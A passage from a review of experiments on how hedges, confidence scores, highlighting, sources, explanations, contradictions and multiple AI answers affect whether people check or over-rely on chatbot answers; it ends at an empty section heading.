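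Since the hedges were equally common on right and wrong answers, people must have had another way to tell the answers apart. Most likely, the hedges prompted them to check. Participants who saw first-person hedges reported searching the internet for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the plain ones. In written comments, 13 people who saw either kind of hedge said the AI's uncertainty led them to do their own search, and 11 said it led them to use the links. But recorded clicks on links did not rise with first-person hedges, so the evidence of extra checking is mostly self-reported.

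The two kinds of hedge may also have worked differently. The percentages below compare hedged and plain answers within the same group.

| | Plain answers | Hedged answers |
|---|---|---|
| First-person group: matched the AI | 79.5% | 73.4% |
| First-person group: correct | 73.6% | 75.7% |
| Impersonal group: matched the AI | 84.7% | 70.9%* |
| Impersonal group: correct | 69.4% | 70.3% |

People who saw first-person hedges did about as well on the plain answers as on the hedged ones, and better on both than people who saw no hedges. They seem to have become warier of the whole system, the first of the three reactions predicted earlier. People who saw impersonal hedges followed hedged answers much less often than plain ones. This is closer to the second prediction, that readers use hedges to decide which answers to doubt. Doing so helped them little here because the hedges were placed at random.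 The evidence for this contrast is indirect because the researchers did not set out to test it.

People without AI were faster and more accurate than those who saw unhedged AI answers. Almost all of them searched the internet, while most people who saw the AI's answer didn't. First-person hedges recovered most of the accuracy that people lost by using the AI. That is a good result when half of the AI's answers are wrong. If 95% of the answers were right, hedging half of them the same way would lead readers to check many correct answers unnecessarily.

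### From "maybe" to "I'm certain"

A hedge can express anything from slight doubt to near ignorance. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) measured how often people relied on an AI agent when its answers began with different phrases.

| Phrase | How often people relied on the AI |
|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
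| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

All of the percentages are multiples of four, as they would be if about 25 people had judged each phrase, so small differences mean little. But the overall trend is clear, including a sharp drop for phrases that combine "not sure" with "maybe". People also relied heavily on plain statements, so in many cases a system can persuade people just by leaving out words that express doubt. The study dates from January 2024 and used phrases typical of the chat models of the time, whose most common expression of doubt was "I'm not sure".

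Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, tested whether such phrases work the same way in other languages. They first had three models from 2024, GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3.1, answer multiple-choice exam questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. Because models rarely state their confidence unless asked, the researchers prompted them to include a phrase in every answer saying how confident they were. Crowdworkers sorted GPT-4o's phrases into weak, moderate and strong, and the researchers trained classifiers to sort the Llama models' phrases.

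GPT-4o's wording reflected how much people usually hedge in each language. Weak phrases made up 59% of those it used in Japanese, where people hedge a lot in ordinary speech, while strong phrases made up 80% in Mandarin and 42% in English. The share of its strongly worded answers that were wrong ranged from 11% in English to 18% in Mandarin. Llama's were wrong much more often.

The researchers then recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese. Each person saw 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in the other language, along with the opening words of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's...". For each question, they chose whether to rely on the AI or look the answer up. The table shows how often they relied on strong phrases, together with GPT-4o's error rate when it used such phrases on the exam questions. Multiplying the two estimates how often a person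 would rely on a strongly worded answer that is wrong.

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance on strong phrases | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| Strongly worded answers that were wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Estimated overreliance | 7% | 9% | 10% | 12% |

The same bilingual people were also more likely to rely on an answer hedged in Japanese than on one hedged in English. If speakers of a language hedge out of politeness or habit, a hedge gives the listener less reason to think that the speaker is unsure. A developer who tuned a model's hedges on English speakers could therefore produce warnings that Japanese speakers ignore.

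Rathi and colleagues conclude that this cancels out the benefit of the extra hedges in Japanese. Their estimate of overreliance doesn't quite establish that, because it covers only strongly worded answers, which are a smaller share of answers in Japanese than in English. The estimate also combines errors on exam questions with people's reactions to geography trivia, so it is better for comparing languages than for predicting how often real users rely on wrong answers.

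*Confronting verbalized uncertainty* (Xu, Song and Lee, 2025), which Rathi and colleagues cite, found instead that people trusted a moderately unsure model most. In the experiment, 156 people played Codenames, a game in which players guess which words on the table a one-word clue refers to. They had help from a simulated LLM that sounded very unsure, moderately unsure or very sure. The moderately unsure version also led to the highest satisfaction and performance, and all three results held whether or not the advice was accurate. If people simply preferred confidence, they should have trusted the very sure version most.

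### Why the results differ

One possible reason is that the trivia questions have factual answers, while the link between a clue and a word in Codenames is a matter of interpretation. An adviser who is unsure of a capital city looks ignorant, like the chatbot that was unsure of the library's opening hours, but one who is certain about a Codenames clue may seem not to understand the game. Players can also judge for themselves whether a suggested word fits the clue, whereas few people can tell whether a capital they half remember is right. This explanation is a guess, because no experiment has varied the type of question while keeping the hedges the same.

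How often people rely on a hedged answer also depends on the choice they face. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, people relied on the AI 4% of the time when it said "I'm not sure, maybe it's", yet participants in the medical study agreed with 73% of the answers that began with a first-person hedge. The trivia phrases stopped before the answer, so people could judge only the tone. Participants in the medical study read a whole answer with reasons and links, and had to choose yes or no regardless of what they thought of the AI. Even those who never saw the AI's answers matched them 58% of the time. The 4% and 73% figures measure different things, and neither shows what share of users would act on a hedged answer in ordinary use.

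Experiments also differ in whether the hedges match the AI's accuracy. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) found in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* that participants were more likely to accept an AI's recommendations when it expressed high confidence, even if the recommendations were wrong. They were more likely to reject correct recommendations when its confidence was low and didn't match its accuracy. Participants found the AI more useful when its confidence was high, but also when it was well calibrated.

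An example with invented numbers shows how much calibration can matter. Suppose a system gives 100 answers, 70 of them right, to a reader who can't check any of them. The reader follows 80% of the plain answers and 40% of the hedged ones. The system might hedge no answers, 50 at random, or 50 that include 25 of the 30 wrong ones.

| | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Share of followed answers that are right |
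|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 56 | 24 | 70% |
| Random hedges | 42 | 18 | 70% |
| Hedges that track accuracy | 46 | 14 | 77% |

Random hedges make a user follow fewer answers, but the ones she follows are no more likely to be right. When hedges track accuracy, a larger share of the answers she follows are right, even though she reacts to every hedge the same way. She still follows ten fewer right answers than she would with no hedging, because 25 of the hedged answers are right and she can't tell which.

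The hedges in the medical study were random, yet they helped. Participants could search the internet, so a hedge could prompt them to find a source that showed whether the answer was right. Readers who can't check, or don't think it worth the effort, depend on the system to hedge the answers that are more likely to be wrong. Percentages and highlighted words also help only if they point to the weaker answers.

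The effect of a hedge also depends on how hard the question is. The trivia, film and medical questions were all ones that most participants couldn't answer from memory, so they had to rely on the AI or a search. In the advice experiment by Colombatto and Fleming, people changed their minds more often when the images were harder to tell apart. On an easy question, readers may go with what they already know and pay little attention to the AI's tone, so results from hard questions probably overstate the effect of hedges on everyday questions.

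The age of the studies may also matter, since the medical answers came from 2023 and the models in the language study from 2024. People's reactions to a phrase such as "I'm not sure" probably depend on how good they expect AI to be, though perhaps not much on which model wrote it. If expectations have risen since 2023, readers may now take a plain answer as more confident than participants did then. They might treat a hedge from a usually reliable system as a serious warning, or as mere modesty.

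## Experiments on confidence scores, highlighting and sources

Besides hedging, an interface can indicate how far to trust an answer by displaying a confidence score, highlighting the lowest-confidence words, or listing sources. These cues may prompt readers to check the answer, but they can also lead readers to skip checking if they treat a high score or a list of sources as proof that someone has already done it.

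### Uncertainty about answers, steps and words

The medical study by Villavicencio and colleagues compared displays with three levels of detail. The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups of 48, all of whom saw the same answers from the model GPT-4o-mini. One group saw no information about uncertainty, and each of the others saw one display:

- **Whole answer.** The researchers asked the model to rate its own uncertainty from 0% to 100%. They put the number below the answer, with a bar whose red part grew with the uncertainty.
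- **Reasoning steps.** The model split the answer into a central claim and arguments for or against it, then rated its uncertainty about each. The researchers adjusted these ratings with a published method and displayed them in a diagram that linked the arguments to the claim.
- **Single words.** The researchers took the probability that the model had given each word as it wrote, and shaded the less probable words in darker red. Participants could hover over a word to see its score, or move a slider to highlight only the most uncertain words.

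Models generate text in tokens, which can be whole words or parts of words. For a word made of several tokens, the researchers averaged the logarithms of the tokens' probabilities, converted the average back into a probability and subtracted it from 1 to get the word's uncertainty. If the tokens had probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the word's probability would be 0.71 and its uncertainty 29%.

This score measures how predictable a word was, not whether the statement is true. It can be low just because "common" and "frequent" would fit equally well. If a model has learned a falsehood, every word of it may score high.

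In the table, an asterisk marks a significant difference from the group that saw no uncertainty.

| | No uncertainty | Whole answer | Reasoning steps | Single words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0%* |
| Agreed when it was right | 82.7% | 76.6% | 82.0% | 88.6% |
| Agreed when it was wrong | 51.7% | 55.1% | 51.9% | 57.3% |
| Final answer was correct | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |
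| Reported relying on the AI's answer | 67.5% | 64.7% | 74.3%* | 63.5% |
| Clicked a link | 55.7% | No significant change | 31.8%* | No significant change |
| Searched the web | 34.2% | No significant change | 24.7%* | No significant change |
| Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | 4.25 | 4.09* | 3.96* | 4.16 |

These figures come from the confirmatory models, which tested the researchers' hypotheses. The paper gives different values in places. For example, one table lists the first group's agreement with wrong answers as 47%, not 52%. Average confidence in the AI's answers was lowest with the diagram in the confirmatory models, but highest with it in a later exploratory analysis.

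Shading words raised agreement with both right and wrong answers by about 6 percentage points, so the gains on right answers and the losses on wrong ones cancelled out. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the shading reassured people, because readers who see only a few red words may assume that the rest is safe. Some participants used the shading to decide what to verify, while others found it distracting. Overall, it neither increased nor reduced checking.

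Participants who saw the diagram of reasoning steps clicked fewer links and ran fewer searches, and one explained that the AI had already summarised the key information. But the searches they gave up may have been mostly unnecessary, since they ran searches on 34% of the wrong answers and only 16% of the right ones. The group without uncertainty information searched 34% of the time, with no significant difference between right and wrong answers. The diagram may therefore have helped people decide what to check, though they still accepted about half of the wrong answers. They were also no faster, perhaps because reading the diagram took as long as the searches it saved. The evidence on links is harder to interpret, because a second model in the paper gives much lower click rates for the same group (12% for right answers and 20% for wrong ones).

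The score for the whole answer had little effect on how much people checked the AI's answers or agreed with them, but it did make people less sure of their own answers. The researchers suspect that uncertainty estimates from LLMs are too overconfident to help much. Yet the scores in this study were fairly informative. The four wrong answers had uncertainty scores of 87%, 75%, 55% and 42%, while three of the four right ones had 52%, 21% and 7%. A reader who rejected every answer that scored above 50% would have got five of these seven questions right, or 71%, while the people who saw the scores got 62% right over all eight questions. Seven questions are too few to show that the scores were well calibrated, but participants seem to have made poor use of them. Some complained that they didn't know how the AI got the numbers. An uncertainty of 87% on a yes-or-no question could mean that the opposite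 answer is probably right, or just that the AI's answer is close to a guess.

Many participants also checked answers without being prompted. Nearly all had a degree, the topic was medical and every answer had a search panel beside it, so a warning had less to add than it might in everyday use. People who checked often failed to find the mistake. One answer included the false claim that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved the drug spironolactone for acne. One of the sources listed below it was titled "Off-label use of spironolactone in acne". Off-label means that the regulator has not approved the drug for that purpose, so readers who noticed the title and knew the term could tell that the answer was wrong.

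The experiment can't separate the effect of the level of detail from the effect of its presentation. The bar, the diagram and the shading had different layouts, and the researchers calculated the uncertainty differently for each. The diagram also reorganised the answer into arguments. Villavicencio and colleagues reply that each level needs its own method, and that forcing them into one format would have been unrealistic. Their defence is reasonable, but we still don't know whether people checked less because of the uncertainty scores or because a diagram of arguments looks thorough. Testing the same diagram without scores on another group would help to settle this.

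Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, had more success with confidence levels. Their 108 participants answered each of 20 questions about planning meals for diabetes three times, first alone, then with an AI's suggestion, and finally with the suggestion and one of six aids. At the second step, when the AI was wrong, participants abandoned 94 of the 203 right answers they had given alone.

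One group of 18 saw the AI's confidence alongside their own, and their decisions became significantly more accurate, although they didn't come to trust the AI more. By then they were answering each question for the third time, which may have helped, but two other groups had just as many attempts and did not improve significantly. Perhaps comparing the two confidence levels helped people decide when to defer to the AI. The comparison would be less useful for the medical questions, since few participants knew enough to form a well-founded opinion. Each group had only 18 people, so the result needs repeating.

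### What readers think "confidence" means

A confidence score helps readers decide what to check only if they know what it refers to. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight Americans aged 16 to 29 who used AI at least weekly, and showed them chatbot mock-ups with confidence ratings. Some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already double-checked, so she "wouldn't need to do that". Several switched between meanings during the interview.

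These meanings give readers different reasons to check. If "85% confident" is the chance that an answer is right, about one such answer in seven is wrong, and a reader should check the important ones. If it is the share of the answer that is accurate, every such answer contains a mistake. If it means the system has already verified the answer, the score replaces the reader's own check.

The interviewees still wanted confidence ratings, and one said a rating would help them decide "how much research I should put in myself". Most preferred percentages to labels such as "high confidence", because numbers seemed more exact. They reacted badly to the idea of a confident answer that turned out to be wrong, and one said such an error would probably make them stop using AI.

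Warren and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least once a month. About 95% said they sometimes verified AI answers, 4% said they never did and 1% said they always did. They most often looked for more information online, reviewed the AI's sources or read what other people had said about the topic. Asking the AI how confident it was ranked among the least common methods. Yet 79% considered it important to know when a chatbot is unsure about health, and 59% said the same of everyday matters such as recipes and trips. People may want to be told about uncertainty without having to ask, or they may doubt that a chatbot can judge its own answers.

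People who say they verify answers some of the time may do little checking. On average, respondents neither agreed nor disagreed that they check only when an answer seems obviously false, and someone who does that may still report verifying answers.

The third part of the study was an experiment with 5,151 people. Each saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong. Some participants saw it with no cue. Others saw one of five:

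- a label giving high or low confidence
- the same label in a more prominent speech bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- source icons
- source icons with confident or doubtful wording, such as "Plant experts agree" or advice to double-check

The researchers varied the stated confidence independently of whether the answer was right. People who saw high confidence rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 on average, and those who saw low confidence rated it at 3.62. Right answers also averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62. Stated confidence therefore affected ratings as much as correctness did, though both effects were small. People had trouble spotting mistakes even in the gardening answer, which told them to water a snake plant every day.

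No cue led to significantly more or less trust than having none. Labels and source icons led to slightly more trust than percentages, even though the interviewees preferred numbers. Participants saw the sources only in a screenshot and couldn't open them, so the icons could only reassure them.

The researchers then told participants whether the answer was right and asked again how much they would trust the chatbot. The type of cue no longer made a significant difference. Among participants who had seen an expression of confidence, trust rose by 0.45 points on the five-point scale if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong. Across right and wrong answers combined, trust fell by 0.57 after high confidence and 0.41 after low confidence. Warren and colleagues conclude that a system should err on the side of caution, because a confident mistake breaks the expectation that the cue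 created. Some of the larger fall after high confidence may reflect a higher starting point.

The cues can still matter even though these effects disappeared, because AI users often never learn whether an answer was right. But the participants made no decisions and couldn't look anything up, so the results concern their opinions of a chatbot, not whether they would check its answers.

### Sources that support the answer and sources that don't

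Unlike confidence scores, sources give readers something to check. But several people Warren and colleagues interviewed also took the presence of sources as a sign that the AI had researched its answer. One said a link made it seem that the system "actually went in and did research". Another said she probably wouldn't look into the sources if she were in a rush. Interviewees preferred to see the relevant excerpt beside the claim, so they wouldn't have to search a whole page for it.

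A hedge might encourage people to open the sources. Sohn, Hong and Park tested this in *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, a pilot study for a workshop in November 2025. Six people saw a chatbot's answers to trivia questions, and half the answers were wrong. Some answers began with "I'm not sure". Some came with a link to a page that supported the answer, and others with a working link to an unrelated page. Participants had to accept or reject each answer. They could press a "View Source" button first but couldn't search elsewhere.

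Participants opened the source for 70% of the hedged answers and 30% of the others. After opening it, they accepted 58% of the answers with a matching source and 16% of those with an unrelated one. The hedges seem to have prompted participants to check the source and, through that, influenced which answers they accepted.

The rest of the evidence is weaker. The researchers report that hedges reduced acceptance more when the source was unrelated (from 60% to 50%) than when it matched (from 63% to 57%). There were 60 answers of each type, so hedging lowered the number accepted by six with unrelated sources and four with matching ones, a difference of only two answers.

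Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. Together, they imply that when participants didn't open an answer's sources, they accepted nearly all of the answers with unrelated sources but only about 62% of those with matching sources, though they had no obvious way to tell the two apart. Sohn and colleagues also didn't report acceptance separately for right and wrong answers, so it is unclear whether the extra checking led to better decisions.

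Still, checking rose much more than in the medical study of hedges, where recorded clicks on links did not increase. The difference may be due to a prominent button and the lack of any other way to check, or to chance, with only six participants.

Sohn and colleagues cite earlier research in which a citation raised trust even when it was irrelevant, but people who checked a mismatched source trusted the answer much less. Warren and colleagues summarise another experiment in which people who verified the sources got better at judging when to rely on the AI, though they still sometimes relied on it too much.

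### Passages, whole articles and explanations

A reader who opens a source still has to find the relevant part. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) measured how well people check answers when given different material to check them with. They told 162 people that an AI had extracted facts from three articles about threatened animals, such as the location of a study or its main finding. Participants judged whether each of 15 extracted answers was correct. On average, 30% were plausible but false versions that the researchers had asked a model to write. One false answer placed a Scottish study in Alberta, Canada.

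As supporting material, a third of the participants had the whole article, and another third had only the three paragraphs that best matched the answer. The researchers selected these paragraphs with a standard search method that compares their words with the answer's. The remaining participants had an explanation by an LLM and couldn't see the article.

| | Whole article | Three passages | LLM explanation |
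|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Workload (0 to 20) | 11.6 | 9.7 | 9.5 |
| Judgements that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Right answers accepted (estimate) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers accepted (estimate) | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| Trust in the AI's answers (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

The two rows of estimates follow from the other rows. If people accepted a share r of the right answers and a share w of the wrong ones, they accepted 0.7r + 0.3w of all answers and judged 0.7r + 0.3(1 − w) correctly. The first minus the second is 0.6w − 0.3. With explanations, the difference was 0.865 − 0.808 = 0.057, so w is about 0.6. The estimates are rough, but they agree with the researchers' finding that people with explanations were significantly worse at detecting wrong answers.

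Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups. People with explanations missed more errors but rejected fewer right answers, and most of the answers were right. Which material works best therefore depends on how often the AI is wrong. If people behaved the same way when half of the answers were wrong, they would judge about 69% correctly with explanations and 82% with either passages or the whole article. If only 5% were wrong, the figures would be about 95% with explanations, 84% with passages and 90% with the article.

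People trusted the explanations no more than other participants trusted the passages or the article, but they trusted the AI's original answers more than those participants did. So an explanation can make an answer seem more reliable even when people don't find the explanation itself especially reliable.

The instructions may account for much of this. Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain why it thought the answer was correct or not, but they had asked the model to justify the answer whether or not it was true. The model sometimes pointed out the error anyway, but it must often have defended a false statement. Participants who believed that a second AI had checked the answer had good reason to accept it without checking it themselves. The researchers acknowledge that an explanation giving the case for and against the answer might work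 better.

In an exploratory analysis, Irons and colleagues separated short facts, such as a location, from lists and summaries. The material people were given made no clear difference to their accuracy on short facts. On lists and summaries, people with the whole article were more accurate than people with explanations, and probably more accurate than people with passages, although the second difference could be due to chance. Three paragraphs may not contain everything needed to verify a summary of a whole article. If so, the passages would make people too suspicious, which would explain why they rejected about one right answer in six.

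Nearly everyone in these results had opened the supporting material, because the researchers excluded the articles for which participants hadn't done so. The experiment therefore measures how well people check with different materials, but not how many would choose to check.

### Conversational chatbots and a button to verify

People may also be less inclined to check a chatbot that talks like a person. Liao and Sundar's *Chat but Verify* reports an experiment in which 477 people used what they thought was a new AI health assistant. Each chose a question from a list and got a false answer from a more or less conversational version of the assistant. One answer claimed that ginger could treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

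Participants found the false information more credible when the assistant was more conversational. Liao and Sundar attribute this to a weaker "negative machine heuristic", their term for the assumption that machines are mechanical and lack human intuition and judgement. People were less likely to think this of a conversational assistant, and so were less wary of what it told them.

The researchers also varied what participants could do about their doubts. According to McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, a news article from Penn State, there were four versions:

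- no verification feature
- a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect
- a button that participants could click to check whether evidence supported the answer
- the same kind of button, which they had to click before they could continue

The warning icon alone didn't reduce trust. Nearly half of the people offered a button clicked it, and trust fell only among those who did. The icon gave people a reason to doubt the answer but left them to check it themselves, whereas the button gave them a quick way to check. This fits the decision rule for when checking is worth the effort.

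The results from the optional button alone can't show that verification reduced trust, because the people who clicked it may have been more sceptical to begin with. The compulsory button provides better evidence because everyone had to click it. Every answer in the experiment was false, so any loss of trust was an improvement. With a chatbot that is usually right, a good verification tool would also have to increase trust in true answers, which the experiment didn't test. A button that runs a poor check could do as much harm as an explanation that supports a false answer, because readers who have clicked it have even less reason to look further.

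## Experiments that show people conflicting AI answers

Readers can sometimes catch an AI's mistake without looking anything up, because the AI contradicts itself. An explanation may undermine the answer it should support. The same question asked twice may also bring two different answers, because a language model chooses its words partly at random. If the question has a correct answer, a conflict proves that at least one statement is wrong, but the reader still has to work out which. (On questions of value, two conflicting answers may both be defensible.)

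### Contradictions within one answer

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer questions such as whether it is illegal to collect rainwater in Colorado. Participants could send as many messages as they liked but couldn't search the web themselves. They took contradictions as a sign that the system was unreliable, and one trusted it less because it didn't answer "these simple questions consistently".

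The researchers then ran an experiment in which 308 people answered difficult questions with help from "Theta", a fictional AI. The researchers had prepared Theta's answers with ChatGPT and Perplexity. Each answer was either right or wrong, with or without an explanation, and with or without links to sources. Each participant saw all eight combinations. An explanation here was the supporting detail that chatbots usually add to an answer, which may have little to do with how the model arrived at that answer.

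Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources increased reliance on right answers, though by less than explanations did, and reduced it on wrong ones. When the explanation for a wrong answer contradicted itself, people relied on the answer less than when the explanation was consistent or when there was none. A chatbot that gives its reasons may therefore mislead people less than one that gives only its conclusion, but only if people can see that the reasons are flawed.

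Only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, so a reader who relied on contradictions to spot errors would have missed the other nine. The contradictions also occurred naturally, so those three answers may have been less convincing for other reasons.

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) dealt with this second problem in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* by controlling which answers contained contradictions. In August 2025, 604 people each answered eight two-option questions with Theta's help. Half of Theta's answers were right, and half of the answers in each group, right and wrong, contradicted themselves. One question was whether people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal. In the contradictory version of the right answer, Theta said that they can, then added that diving in the area "has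 been completely banned".

| Theta's answer | How often participants agreed with it |
|---|---|
| Consistent | 85% |
| Contradictory | 62% |
| Right | 71% |
| Wrong | 80% |

A contradiction lowered agreement with Theta by 23 percentage points, while the difference in agreement between right and wrong answers could have been due to chance. Contradictory answers may still have had some influence, since people who ignored Theta and guessed would have agreed with it about half the time.

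Like the randomly placed hedges in the medical study, the contradictions were equally common in right and wrong answers, so they didn't help people find the wrong ones.

Some participants had first watched a video, less than five minutes long, that presented LLMs as machines and explained how they generate text. They agreed with 87% of the consistent answers and 57% of the contradictory ones, a wider gap than in the other groups. Videos that presented LLMs as tools or companions did not have this effect, and overall agreement was about the same in every group. Learning how LLMs work seems to have made people more sensitive to contradictions without making them warier in general.

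Contradictions are also easy to check, because both statements are already on the page. Blanchard and colleagues point out that people in a cooperative exchange seldom assess whether a statement is true unless something prompts them to. A contradiction can be that prompt if the reader notices it.

### Several answers to the same question

Most differences between repeated answers are harmless. For *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) asked ChatGPT 20 questions about common misconceptions in September 2023 and compared 60 pairs of answers. The most common difference was in wording. In other pairs, the main answer was the same but one version gave more details, different details or a fuller account of the same details. The most serious difference was a change in the main answer.

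To test how people respond to such a change, the researchers then asked 252 people to read one, two or three AI-generated passages about which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Some passages correctly named the United Kingdom and others named Germany. All credited universities and research institutes, with British or German examples to match. Participants answered three comprehension questions, one each about the main answer, a detail that varied with it and a detail that all the passages shared.

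People who read conflicting passages thought the AI was less capable but scored higher on comprehension. Both effects were stronger with two passages than with three. Lee and colleagues also estimated that, with two passages, a more accurate AI would lead to a smaller drop in perceived capability and a larger gain in comprehension. Three passages had a negative effect on both.

The third passage may have done so badly because it added nothing. There were only two possible answers, so it had to repeat one of the others in different words. It also created a majority, which may have given some readers an excuse to stop comparing the passages. The experiment can't separate these explanations. It also used a single question, so three answers with different evidence might work better.

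Showing people more AI answers doesn't necessarily increase their workload or lower their trust. Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, gave 19 people at a university one of four questions, such as who invented the lightbulb. Each person answered alone, then with one answer from GPT-4, with ten answers, and with ten answers in which similar passages had matching colours. After each set, participants rated their workload on NASA-TLX and their trust in the AI. The researchers found no statistically significant differences in either rating. But with so few people, only a very large effect would have shown up, so the study doesn't show that ten answers are as easy to read as one.

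In interviews, participants compared the answers and took agreement as a sign of accuracy. One said that ten answers gave "a little bit more confirmation", and another found the system "pretty reliable" because the answers overlapped so much. A third said disagreement would lower their trust if the question was about something rare, but also took the variety of facts in the answers as evidence that the AI was "really knowledgeable", whether or not the facts were true.

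GPT-4's answers to a logic puzzle in the study show that agreement can mislead. Keira is the eldest child in her family and has a brother. Clarissa and Olive are both youngest children, but Clarissa has a brother while Olive has a sister. Which of the three has an elder brother? It must be Clarissa, but in one set of ten answers, eight began by naming Keira, so a majority vote would have picked the wrong person. Five of those eight also stated that Keira's brother must be younger, so a reader who followed the reasoning could have found the mistake. Newer models make fewer such mistakes, but counting votes will still give the wrong answer whenever a model gets most of its attempts wrong.

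### Panels of AI advisers

People can also consult several AI systems instead of asking one system several times. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested this with 348 people from a Japanese crowdsourcing platform. Each participant judged 50 cases of one kind:

- whether an American earned more than $50,000 a year in the 1990s
- whether a defendant would reoffend within two years
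- whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet a partner again

In the main study, 260 participants made a prediction, read the advice of one, three or five AIs, and then made a final prediction. The advisers were decision trees, simple models that reach a prediction through a series of yes-or-no tests. GPT-4o wrote a short explanation of each prediction. Every adviser was right in exactly 70% of the cases, and participants were right 64% of the time before seeing any advice.

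In two of the tasks, people made better decisions with three AIs than with one. Average accuracy rose from 71% to 74% on the income task, and median accuracy rose from 64% to 68% on the dating task. The reoffending task showed no significant difference. Five AIs were not significantly better than one in any task.

Participants gained less from the larger panels than they might have. If the advisers' errors had been independent, a majority vote of three would have been right 78% of the time and a majority vote of five 84%. The real majorities were probably less accurate, because the trees were trained on the same data and would have shared some errors. Still, Tsuchiya and Baba note that earlier studies usually found simple averaging or majority voting more accurate than people's own choices between advisers.

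The size of the majority affected how much people followed it. The table covers the panels of five AIs. "Corrections accepted" is relative AI reliance and "right answers kept" is relative self-reliance, both measured by treating the majority's answer as the AI's answer.

| Task | Measure | All five agreed | Four against one | Three against two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Corrections accepted | 99% | 80% | 31% |
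| Income | Right answers kept | 20% | 51% | 68% |
| Reoffending | Corrections accepted | 68% | 35% | 22% |
| Reoffending | Right answers kept | 58% | 50% | 84% |
| Dating | Corrections accepted | 63% | 43% | 24% |
| Dating | Right answers kept | 44% | 62% | 67% |

When the panel was unanimous, people accepted more corrections but also gave up more of their own right answers, at least in the income and dating tasks. When one panel member dissented, people's accuracy still improved in all three tasks after they read the advice. When the panel split three to two, their accuracy didn't improve significantly in any task.

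Participants also became more confident in their predictions when a panel of three was unanimous, and less confident when it split two to one. Yet their accuracy improved after such splits in every task, so users who judge a panel by how confident it makes them could reject one that improves their decisions.

Tsuchiya and Baba attribute part of the effect of a unanimous panel to conformity, in which people change their judgement to match a group's. One participant wrote that "repeated similar opinions felt pressuring". But participants' average ratings of the pressure they felt from the AI were only 1.1 to 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6, and were no higher with larger panels. It can also be sensible to follow five advisers who agree, because their agreement is evidence, and some participants gave this reason. In a second study, the researchers gave a panel of three AIs human faces, names and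 a conversational tone. People followed its advice about as often as the plain panel's and were about as accurate.

The researchers attribute the poor results of three-to-two splits to confusion and information overload. Participants' ratings offer little support for this, because those with five AIs didn't report more confusion than those with one. But the researchers asked about confusion only once, at the end, so participants who found only the close splits confusing might not have reported it.

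Another possible explanation is that the cases that split the panel were harder. Tsuchiya and Baba used the splits that happened to occur rather than setting them, and models tend to disagree about difficult cases. On incomes and dating, participants were less confident about these cases even before they saw the advice. A three-to-two majority is also weak evidence, so people may have been right to give it little weight. Showing different people the same cases with different splits could separate the effects of disagreement and difficulty.

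### Explanations for and against a claim

A system can also create a conflict deliberately by arguing both sides. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* with 80 crowdworkers who checked factual claims. Those who read an LLM's explanation of why a claim was true or false worked faster than those who used a search engine and were about as accurate, but they relied too much on the explanation when it was wrong.

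Si and colleagues then had the model explain both why each claim might be true and why it might be false. This reduced overreliance, but people who read both sides did not do significantly better than people who used the search engine. Giving people search results and explanations together was also no better than search results alone. The study had only about 16 people in each group, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

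This partly supports the idea, which Irons and colleagues also raised, that presenting arguments for and against a claim might work better than a one-sided explanation. Presenting both sides may not work better than search because the model does so for every claim, however clear the facts are. A contradiction that arises without prompting may indicate that a particular answer is doubtful, but arguments written on request do not. Readers have to judge which of two fluent arguments is sound, and those who don't know the subject may have little basis for choosing. Search results at least provide evidence that the model didn't write.

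In a debate between AI systems, each side could also answer the other's arguments. Tsuchiya and Baba suggest that AIs could debate before the user sees any advice, and the user could then read their consensus or a summary of the pros and cons. This would save the user effort, but they warn that it could also filter out disagreements the user needed to see.

### The mental effort of comparing alternatives

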